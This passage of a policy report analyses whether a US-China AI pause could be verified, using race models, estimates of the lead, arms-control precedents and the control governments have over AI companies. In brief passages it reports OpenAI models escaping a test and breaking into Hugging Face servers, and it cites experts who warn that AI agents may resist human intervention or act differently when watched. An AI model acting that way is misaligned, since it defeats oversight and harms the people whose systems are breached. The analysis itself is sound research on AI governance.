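A hidden project that runs at a quarter of the normal pace needs two years to close a six-month lead and one year to close a three-month lead. If inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of finding it each month, as in the earlier example of a hidden site, the probability that they find it before the rival draws level is 0.71 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. Under the same inspections, a leader that needs a detection probability of 0.7 could therefore sign with a six-month lead but not with a three-month one.

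The leader also needs time to restart its own work. If its laboratories take two months to restart while the exposed rival openly works at full speed, the leader loses another two months. In the top row of the table, it would end up only one month ahead.

### The view from second place

If the leader cheats instead, by continuing development at a quarter of its normal pace for 12 months, its lead grows from six months to nine. The laggard has no lead of its own to offset this, so it might seem to need better detection than the leader does.

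The laggard also has to consider what would happen without a pause. Suppose it expects the gap to widen from six months to twelve over a year of open racing, but only to nine under a pause with undetected cheating by the leader. It would then be three months better off with the pause despite the cheating, so it could accept very weak monitoring. It might also want a pause because an accident in the leader's laboratories could harm everyone.

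A laggard that is catching up would expect to lose from the same pause even if both sides complied. If it expected a year of racing to cut the gap from six months to two, pausing for that year would leave it four months further behind than racing would. Salib expects China to refuse a pause that fixes it in second place in this way.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a similar objection from countries without nuclear weapons in the 1960s. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the core of a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Many other governments complained that it would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. American intelligence had judged that several of these countries could build a bomb within a decade. Most countries eventually joined, after the superpowers added promises to share civilian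 nuclear technology. The treaty also commits the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, but it sets no date.

China is much closer to the front in AI than most of those countries were in nuclear weapons, so it could demand more. The kind of limit matters too. A freeze on all large training runs would keep China behind, whereas a cap at the level of the best American models would let Chinese companies catch up legally. Beijing would probably prefer the cap, but under it the United States would lose its lead even if nobody cheated.

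### When the leader would rather race

A state that leads in AI can survive more cheating than one that trails, but it may also see less reason to sign an agreement. Signing means giving up a chance to extend its lead, and it may expect to win the race anyway. In the formula, a lead can therefore lower both L, the loss from a missed violation, and G, the gain from mutual restraint.

When the chance of cheating is 0.5, the lowest acceptable detection probability is 1 − G/L, where G is the gain from restraint and L is the feared loss. State A, with a G of 10 and an L of 100, needs a detection probability of 0.9. Suppose a six-month lead lowers its L to 40. A then needs only 0.75 if G stays at 10, but it needs 0.9 again if the lead also lowers G to 4, and 0.95 if it lowers G to 2. A lead makes a state more tolerant only if it reduces L by a larger proportion than it reduces G.

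A large lead is most likely to make a state more tolerant of undetected cheating when the state fears its own technology. A government that thinks its laboratories might lose control of an AI system gains from a pause however far behind its rival is. A lead also gives more protection against cheating if secret projects are slow and the leader can restart quickly.

A leader that expects a great prize within a year or two will probably lean towards racing, especially if it thinks its lead is growing. If it would rather race than have both sides comply, G is negative and better detection will not help. Donald Trump's position seems close to this.

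### What models of technology races add

Mathematical models can show when a lead makes rivals careful or reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

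A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team wins, and its level of safety is

safety = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 1 is as large as the advantage a team would get from abandoning all its precautions. If the leader were any more careful than this, the team in second place would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race has an even chance of ending in disaster. Doubling the lead removes the danger, while raising the enmity to 1 increases the chance of disaster to 0.7.

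Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. In their model, two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1.5 face a 0.25 chance of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability. The chance doubles to 0.5 if each team knows its own capability, and rises to 0.52 if each also knows the other's.

The result that openness may not calm a race depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, a state that performs better by 0.2 might win only 55 per cent of the time in a race that depends heavily on luck, but 98 per cent of the time in a very decisive one. More decisive races are usually more dangerous in this model. When states learn each other's capabilities,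 they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Overall, the risk is lower when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive.

Both models describe a single contest with fixed capabilities and no agreement to break. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), states learn over time and decide whether to use a technology before they understand it. A laggard with little chance of success waits. But a very hostile laggard with a technology that might work may gamble on it, because waiting probably means losing. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and may become more careful, so a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader.

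The length of a lead in months is not a full measure of a state's margin of safety, because a hidden project run by a desperate laggard could cause a disaster long before it caught up. The model leaves out the cost of research and assumes a fixed rate of progress, so we can learn little from it about laggards who give up because the race is too expensive.

Stafford and Trager come closest to modelling an agreement. In their deal, the leader continues its research and shares its older discoveries with a laggard that stops. In one numerical example, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the gap is three or more, the leader stops sharing because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, but it does not always occur. For example,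 when ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out.

Stafford and Trager also tested what happens when the laggard can do research in secret. The deal sometimes collapses, but it can survive even if the leader has no way to check, for instance because the final breakthrough is probably far off and secret research costs more than it is likely to gain. They suggest that a little cheating could help, since it might be too small to worry the leader but still attract laggards who would otherwise refuse the deal.

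Unlike a mutual pause, the deal lets the leader go on to develop the most powerful AI, while the laggard accepts second place and receives technology in return. China might accept shared technology as part of a bargain, but it would be much harder to persuade China to stop while American companies carried on.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Public estimates put the American lead at a few months. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that an American model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap then grew by a day each day because nobody released a better open model.

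The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The American lead therefore depends entirely on companies that keep their weights secret. Some Chinese companies also keep models private, so the gap between the two countries could be smaller than the gap between open and closed models.

Other estimates are slightly longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones and cited an estimate of about four months from Epoch AI. In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) showed that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of test. On one popular index, the gap was shrinking steadily, and a straight-line projection reached zero on 3 December. The average gap over 18 tests had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's measure, which uses a different index,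 still showed a three-month gap.

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the performance gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent. A small percentage gap can still represent several months of work. On Raschka's index, Kimi scored only about 8 per cent lower than the best American model.

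The same gap in months represents a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In these tests, the length of task that a model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles about every 3.6 months. Mozilla's gap of 4.4 months means that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. At METR's faster rate of progress, that difference in ability would take 2.9 months to close.

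The measurements are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. At METR's pace, an error that large equals more than four months of progress, which is longer than the whole gap on Raschka's measure. If the error affected American and Chinese models equally, the gap between them would not change, but a government that tested its own models one way and estimated its rival's another way could badly misjudge it.

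Tests may also be a poor guide to useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projections based on METR's results with data from inside two American companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A lead in real laboratory work could therefore be smaller or larger than the lead on tests.

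If the lead is three months rather than six, a rival working at a quarter of its normal pace would catch up in one year instead of two. At half pace, it would be six months ahead after 18 months.

### How a lead can mislead or disappear

All these estimates compare public models. Suppose the best private American models are three months ahead of the public ones, and the best private Chinese models are one month ahead. A three-month American lead in public models would then mean a real lead of five months. If the two private figures were swapped, the real lead would be one month. Neither government can be sure which case is closer to the truth, although each knows more about its own side.

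Even invited experts find it hard to describe a laboratory's progress in public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret much of that evidence, and a Chinese analyst with no access would know far less.

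Uncertainty about the gap can itself be dangerous. In the collection on the AI race by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A state that is behind and thinks its rival will soon be able to disarm it might attack first, even if the rival is far from having that ability.

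If a rival stole the weights of the leader's best model, the leader could lose its whole lead in a day. Such a theft is more valuable during a pause, because the stolen model stays level with the best in the world, whereas in a race the leader would soon build a better one. If the chance of a successful theft were 2 per cent a month, the chance of at least one over a two-year pause would be about 38 per cent. A leader that wants to rely on its lead therefore has to protect its weights as well as watch its rival.

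Automated research could increase the advantage gained from each month of cheating. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI probably caused most of the speedup.

Suppose a secret project begins at a quarter of the rival's normal pace, and automation then speeds it up by a factor in METR's range of 1.3 to 3. In 12 months it would make 3.9 months of normal progress at the bottom of that range, six months if its speed doubled and nine months at the top. The leader's six-month margin would survive only in the first case.

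The speed-up could also compound, as better AI does better research. If the project's pace started at 0.25 and doubled every six months, it would gain about 2.2 months in the first half-year and 4.3 in the second, enough to overtake a leader six months ahead. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. By then, inspectors who needed a year to find a project would be too late.

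A hidden laboratory would probably not speed up as much as Anthropic has. It would start with weaker models, unless it had stolen better ones, and have fewer chips for experiments. But a leader that assumes its rival will stay at a quarter of its normal pace is guessing about secret research, and the guess becomes less safe the longer the pause lasts.

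## Beliefs about whether AI will be decisive

How much a state fears a missed violation depends on what it thinks the cheater would gain. A government that expects AI to raise productivity by a few per cent may see a hidden training run as a nuisance, while one that expects the winner of an AI race to dominate the world would be terrified by it.

Three beliefs are common, although many officials hold a mixture of them. The "ordinary gains" belief is that AI will bring more output and better weapons, as earlier technologies did, and that rivals will keep competing. The "winner takes all" belief is that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage, one large enough for it to impose its will on the others. The "loss of control" belief is that superintelligence may escape everyone's control, including its builders'.

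### What each belief implies

Suppose a state that expects ordinary gains from AI would gain 5 from mutual restraint and lose 10 from a missed violation. If it puts the chance of cheating at 0.5, it needs a detection probability of only 0.5. But it may not want a limit at all, because a cap on training would also slow its growth. If it values the lost growth at more than 5, G becomes negative and the state refuses.

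For a state that thinks the winner takes all, suppose that winning the race is worth 100, losing it costs 100, and mutual restraint is worth 0. If the state thinks it would win with probability p, it values racing at 100p − 100(1 − p). Restraint saves it from that gamble, and a missed violation makes it lose for certain, so

G = 100(1 − 2p)

L = 200p

If a state puts its chance of winning the race, p, at 0.4, then G is 20, L is 80, and the state needs a detection probability of 0.75 to accept an agreement. If p is 0.45, it needs 0.89. If p is above 0.5, it would rather race. Two confident rivals might each put their own chance at 0.6. They cannot both be right, but no inspection system could bring them to an agreement while they believe this.

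The loss-of-control belief adds a possible disaster, with a payoff of −1,000 for each side. Suppose a state thinks a race has a 0.3 probability of ending in disaster, and that if it doesn't, the state has a 0.6 probability of winning. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 1,000, or −286, so G is 286. If the rival cheats undetected and its secret project is just as dangerous as a race, the state expects 0.7 × (−100) − 0.3 × 1,000, or −370. L is only 84, the difference between the two, because the state would have faced the same risk of disaster in a race. The state should therefore sign even without monitoring.

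This may seem reckless when one missed violation could kill everyone. The answer changes if the state thinks its own laboratories are careful and its rival's are not. If it puts the probability of disaster at 0.05 for a race and 0.6 for a secret rival project, G falls to 31 and L rises to 609.

| Belief | G | L | Lowest acceptable d if c is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gains | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
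| Winner takes all, state expects to lose (p = 0.4) | 20 | 80 | 0.75 |
| Winner takes all, state expects to win (p = 0.6) | −20 | 120 | None is enough |
| Loss of control, race and secret project equally dangerous | 286 | 84 | 0 |
| Loss of control, state trusts only its own laboratories | 31 | 609 | 0.95 |

Two governments that both fear extinction from AI can disagree completely about monitoring, depending mainly on whether they think a race is as dangerous as a secret project.

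Even the state that would sign without monitoring has good reason to ask for it. If the chance of cheating is 0.5, an unmonitored agreement leaves that state with a 0.15 chance of disaster. Catching nine violations in ten would cut that to 0.015. The state might therefore demand near-certain detection during the talks but accept much less in the final agreement. Its rival could easily mistake the demand for a refusal to sign.

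A cheater would also endanger itself, which should lower c. But this protects a state only if its rival also fears losing control of its AI. A rival that thinks the winner takes all will see the same project as a way to win.

### Would superintelligence defeat a nuclear power?

The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could give any state a decisive advantage over a well-prepared nuclear rival. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, and it could not rehearse the attack under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect their controls from networks or find other ways to deliver them. Fearon also does not expect a perfect defence against any weapons that survived. He worries more that AI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

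Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that nuclear specialists find the idea of a decisive advantage hard to accept. He still thinks the United States and China face a real dilemma, in which each has reason to press ahead for fear that the other will.

Fearon's argument is strong when the threat is a sudden disarming attack, but weaker when the threat is a rival that grows far richer over several years, or that learns to disrupt other countries' politics and computer networks without provoking a nuclear response. A false belief in a decisive advantage could still lead a frightened state to attack first.

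### Germ weapons as a test case

The United States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention even though it could barely verify compliance, partly because it saw little military value in the weapons. The convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The US Senate approved the convention unanimously in December 1974.

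The US arms control agency's explanation in 1976, that the weapons were of doubtful military use, came after the vote and could have been an excuse. President Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons in November 1969 is better evidence, because no treaty yet required it. The United States then destroyed its stocks. It would have gone without the weapons anyway, so it gave up almost nothing by signing.

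American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could infect people over a very large area. But the effects were slow and depended on the weather, and the United States could retaliate with its thousands of nuclear warheads instead. It also had an interest in keeping a cheap weapon away from poorer countries.

In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped persuade Soviet leaders that advances in genetics could produce new weapons, and they secretly expanded their germ weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Americans who thought such weapons nearly useless had little reason to expect this. They could judge L from their own view of the weapons, but c depended on Moscow's view.

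American officials sounded much stricter by April 1984, when Vice-President George Bush presented a draft ban on chemical weapons in Geneva and said that no sensible government signs a treaty unless it can verify that it is getting what it contracted for. The United States had already accused Moscow over the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk and the "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. That January, President Reagan had told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

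Beliefs about the usefulness of germ weapons had started to change too. Scientists had learned in the 1970s to move genes between organisms, which made new kinds of germ weapon more plausible. In 1986 a Pentagon official, Douglas Feith, told Congress that germ weapons could no longer be judged militarily insignificant.

Either change could explain a much stricter standard. Suppose a US official in 1972 put G at 2, L at 4 and the chance of cheating at 0.3, and so needed no detection. If the chance of cheating rose to 0.7, the required chance of detection would be 0.79. If L rose to 40 instead, it would be 0.88, and with both changes it would be 0.98.

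The timing suggests that the alleged violations mattered more. They came before Feith's testimony, and the Reagan administration was generally suspicious of Soviet compliance. Bush was also talking about chemical weapons, which armies had used on a huge scale in the First World War. Only weeks earlier, UN investigators had confirmed that they were being used against Iran. His speech is therefore poor evidence of a new view of germ weapons.

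The United States also stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while accusing the Soviet Union of violating it. Leaving would only have freed the United States to build weapons it did not want. A government that had come to see biological weapons as decisive would probably have left.

### What American officials seem to believe

The American government has talked about an AI race for years without settling what the winner would gain. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that could match or surpass people in all areas, which suggests a belief that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 described a race for global dominance, but it promised the winner the power to set standards and "broad economic and military benefits", which could be large without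 being decisive.

Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks losing AI to China would end everything. As Sheehan describes it, Bessent fears that China could disable American cyber and nuclear capabilities and make the United States permanently subservient. Bessent made a more modest case after the Shenzhen summit. AsiaOne reports that he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

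Donald Trump's own view is less clear. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology, but that it also had harmful elements that needed careful management (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). In September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had supported the dialogue with China but warned against any drift towards global governance (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

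Trump uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so his fondness for it is not evidence that he expects machines to surpass people. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term and gave regulators 60 days to work out a legal definition. The need for a definition suggests that his government had not already decided how superintelligence would affect the balance of power.

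American chip policy, more than Bessent's gloomier remarks, also fits a belief that AI will bring large but ordinary gains. Washington has tightened the rules, but in late November it was still willing to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one tier below the best. If officials were sure that the next few years of computing would decide who dominates the world, they would have little reason to allow those sales.

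### Does China want wide use more than superintelligence?

In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) describes China as "obsessed with state control and adoption". On this view, Beijing wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices where it can watch and steer the technology, and cares less about reaching superintelligence first. Sheehan says Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, whereas Americans fit every new result into a story about machines that match human beings.

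Official plans support this. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan to spread the technology through the economy. The plan aimed for more than 70 per cent use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called it a new engine of economic growth. He also said AI must always stay under human control.

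A month earlier, a party journal had published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays on what people need as AI grows stronger. One contributor, Yang Jianlei, called AI a new "production tool" and warned that treating it as another kind of mind could lead to strategic misjudgments. He saw China's strengths as its electricity supply, complete range of industries and millions of factories that could try out the technology.

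But Beijing may be stressing wide use because, with few advanced chips, that is what China can do best. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choice of goals to constraints on their industry as well as to government policy. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab makes a similar point about researchers. Those in China, which has many robots and few chips, tend to expect human-level AI to develop slowly through contact with the physical world, while those in the United States, which has plenty of chips, more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself. If Qian is right, Chinese beliefs could change once Chinese factories produce enough good chips.

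Some Chinese ambitions already go beyond wide use of AI. A 2017 government plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Yang wants China to move from following to leading. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most observers believe. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

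These are mostly companies' goals, and a government can hold a different view. China's purchases of American chips offer some evidence of Beijing's view. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. If Beijing expected a decisive race to end in the next two or three years, it would probably have pushed its companies to buy every chip they could get. It seems to care more about long-term independence, although it may also fear that the United States could tamper with the chips or cut off supplies.

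The claim about wide use therefore describes Chinese policy so far fairly well, but it is a poor basis for predicting what Beijing would do if it had more chips or proof that superintelligence was close.

### How the Chinese discussion changed in 2026

Official Chinese publications were taking loss of control over AI much more seriously by the end of the year. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026), an article on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, responded that more and more people considered loss of control a real risk. It also quoted the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears come from projecting human behaviour onto machines. The article urged countries to keep developing AI while improving the rules.

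In September, Global Times was still quoting experts who called runaway AI an American excuse. Two months later, an article in Qiushi warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language about such a danger in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and the article did not call for a slowdown.

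Qiushi's website repeated the warning on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a summary of the challenges for global AI governance. The article also covered faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and poor countries' lack of computing power. The danger to human survival took up only part of one sentence, so the article does not show that the party now puts it first.

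Chinese specialists disagree among themselves. *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026), a report in Guangming Online, describes a talk by Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for his work on China's internet censorship system. He said that an AI agent needs no consciousness to treat human intervention as an obstacle. He would let AI improve itself, but would not let it approve its own improvements. In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (2026), Fan Yaolin, a researcher at an industry ministry centre, argued that a country should not build AGI first and rely on guardrails afterwards, because a model may behave differently when it detects monitoring.

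The scholar Jiang Yuhao is far less impressed by AI. He argues that huge spending on it has not raised productivity much outside the IT sector, and that today's models mostly handle repetitive tasks that people can spell out as rules. He would probably see little danger in a hidden training run.

### Britain and other spectators

Britain cannot win the AI race, and its politicians have emphasised both the technology's dangers and its contribution to growth. In October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that humanity might lose control of superintelligence completely, though he thought this very unlikely. The next month he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where Britain, the United States, China and others agreed that the most advanced models could cause "catastrophic" harm. In January 2025 a new government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which was mainly about growth,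 and promised twenty times as much public computing power for research by 2030. By late 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians supported a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

In the winner-takes-all calculation, a state with no chance of winning has a p of zero, so it should welcome a US-China limit even with almost no monitoring. But Britain, as an American ally, would suffer less from an American victory than from a Chinese one. If it thinks the United States would probably win and treat it well, it may prefer a race to an agreement that China could secretly break. A country that trusts neither power has more reason to accept such an agreement.

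### Belief and sales talk

People have many reasons to exaggerate what AI will do. A company that says it is close to superintelligence may attract investors. An official who warns of defeat by China may win a bigger budget or stricter export controls, and a Chinese local official can label a project "AI Plus" to get funding. Warnings about danger can also benefit the people who give them. Fan's centre works on cyberspace security, and the July article on Qiushi's website blamed the OpenAI incident on America's lax approach to safety.

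None of this proves that the speakers are insincere. Liang had reason to sound ambitious in front of investors, but he was not speaking for the public, so his remarks are better evidence of his goals than a press release. What people give up is usually even better evidence. Nixon's decision to destroy germ weapons showed that he did not value them much. A government that really feared losing control of AI could restrict its own laboratories first, and one that believed the winner takes all could stop selling chips to its rival. Neither Washington nor Beijing has consistently done either so far.

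### A trade matter or a contest for survival

In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Trump proposed more cooperation on "farm products, energy, super intelligence and other fields". Xi raised AI at the end of a list that included Taiwan, trade, illegal drugs and telephone fraud. He said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. He did not use the term "super intelligence", although the White House had said in September that both leaders had agreed to use it. A summary written by one side may not reflect the talks accurately, but an American who believed that superintelligence would be decisive this century would find the list alarming.

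Suppose one government sees an AI limit as a trade matter and another sees it as part of a contest for survival. The second government asks to search data centres at short notice. The first suspects espionage, because it cannot see why anyone would go to such lengths over software. If it asks for advanced chips in return, the second government believes those chips could be used to destroy it.

The frightened government could try to persuade its rival that the stakes are higher, but this could make the rival either more or less likely to cheat, depending on the argument. If a rival expects ordinary gains and would cheat with a probability of 0.2, then on the earlier figures State A would need to detect 60 per cent of its violations. If A convinces the rival that the winner takes all, the chance of cheating might rise to 0.8, and A would need to detect 97.5 per cent. If A instead convinces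 it that nobody could control the winning system, the chance might fall to 0.1, and A would need to detect only 10 per cent. American officials who repeatedly say that whoever wins AI will rule the world may be making a deal with China harder to verify.

Two governments can sign the same limit for different reasons. Beijing might accept a rule on human control because it wants to control everything in China, while Washington accepts it because it fears an accidental war. The difference will matter when someone breaks the rule. A government that sees the limit as a trade matter will expect a complaint, some talks and perhaps a tariff, but its rival may think there are only weeks left to stop the project that broke the rule.

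## Government control over AI companies

Companies build nearly all of the strongest AI systems, so a company may break an AI limit even if its government intends to comply. The government therefore also has to make its companies comply.

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (Putnam, 1988) distinguishes two ways of breaking an agreement. Voluntary defection is deliberate cheating by a government that expects to gain from it. Involuntary defection happens when a government wants to keep its promise but cannot get the cooperation it needs at home. In the trade talks of the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule, but Congress did not approve the change. Involuntary defection also covers cases where labour unions resist an austerity programme, so it fits the case of an AI company that ignores a training cap.

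In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine deceived the Japanese government and broke Japan's agreement with its Western allies not to sell the Soviet Union certain advanced machine tools. The company sold some anyway, describing them on its export forms as a simpler model. The tools could make quieter submarine propellers. A former employee of a trading firm involved in the deal reported it in 1985, about two years after the machines arrived. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, believed its denials, and acted only after American pressure.

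In the formula, c covers defection by the rival government and by its companies. Suppose State A puts the probability that the rival government will cheat at 0.1, and so needs a detection probability of only 0.1. It then learns that the rival has ten companies capable of breaking the limit, and gives each a 0.03 probability of doing so. The probability that at least one company will break the limit is about 0.26. This raises c to 0.34, and A now needs a detection probability of 0.8, although it trusts the rival government as much as before.

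### From a treaty to a data centre

If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs at 10^26 operations, the treaty alone would probably not bind Google or Alibaba. Each country would need a law against larger runs, and its legislature might delay or weaken that law. An agency would then have to order companies to comply. The agency could overlook a company, or a court could strike down its order.

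Managers would have to turn the government's order into limits on what their engineers and AI systems can run. These internal controls can fail unintentionally, as when OpenAI's models escaped a test in July. The government would then have to give the other side convincing evidence. Even an honest state can fail to do this, as Iraq did after it destroyed weapons in secret and kept poor records.

If the law, the orders, the internal controls and the evidence each had a 95 per cent chance of working, all four would work only about 81 per cent of the time.

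### The chemical precedent

The United States has already had to open private companies to foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997. The treaty covers civilian plants because some ingredients of poison gas are also used to make products such as ink and pesticides. The American chemical industry supported the treaty, partly because it restricts trade with countries that stay out.

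The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention a few days before it took effect, but Congress took almost 18 more months to pass the law implementing it. Inspectors did not enter private American plants until 2000. Other countries with large chemical industries complained that their plants bore the burden of inspection while American plants escaped it.

The law also added exemptions. Under the treaty, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspected state can protect unrelated secrets but has no right to refuse. But the U.S. Code's *National security exception* (1998) lets the president refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". Another exemption forbids inspectors to send chemical samples abroad for analysis. If a plant's owner does not consent to an inspection,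 officials need a warrant that lists details such as the computers that inspectors may examine, the samples they may take and the members of the inspection team (U.S. Code, 1998).

Supporters of the treaty thought the presidential veto violated one of the treaty's basic premises and the rule on samples undermined confidence in the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. They also feared that other countries would use the exemptions as an excuse for their own. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* accused Congress of undercutting an American achievement. By 2025, the veto had gone untested for decades because no member had requested a challenge inspection.

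A law on AI inspections could copy both exemptions. Requiring inspectors to analyse a data centre's records inside the United States would give companies some protection for their trade secrets, although Chinese inspectors might not trust the machines they had to use. A presidential veto over inspections would be worse, because a cheating government would use it to keep inspectors out of the site that mattered most.

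A refusal would give the other side some evidence of cheating. Suppose a cheating rival would certainly refuse a search of its secret site, and an honest one would refuse a search of a sensitive military building with probability 0.3. After a refusal, State A should raise its estimate of the probability of cheating from 0.5 to 0.77. That might justify more questions, but it would not prove a violation.

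### What Washington can order

American law in late 2026 gives the government some influence over which models companies release, but much less over which ones they train. Executive Order 14409 (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities and does not authorise a mandatory licence. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service (2026) pointed out that the arrangement leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

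Ten days later the government acted much more forcefully. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter on 12 June barring all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complied, although it thought the flaw was minor.

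On 26 June the Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos again. The government then relaxed the controls, and Anthropic brought its models back on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters of this kind to restrict sales of chip equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to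 give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have it.

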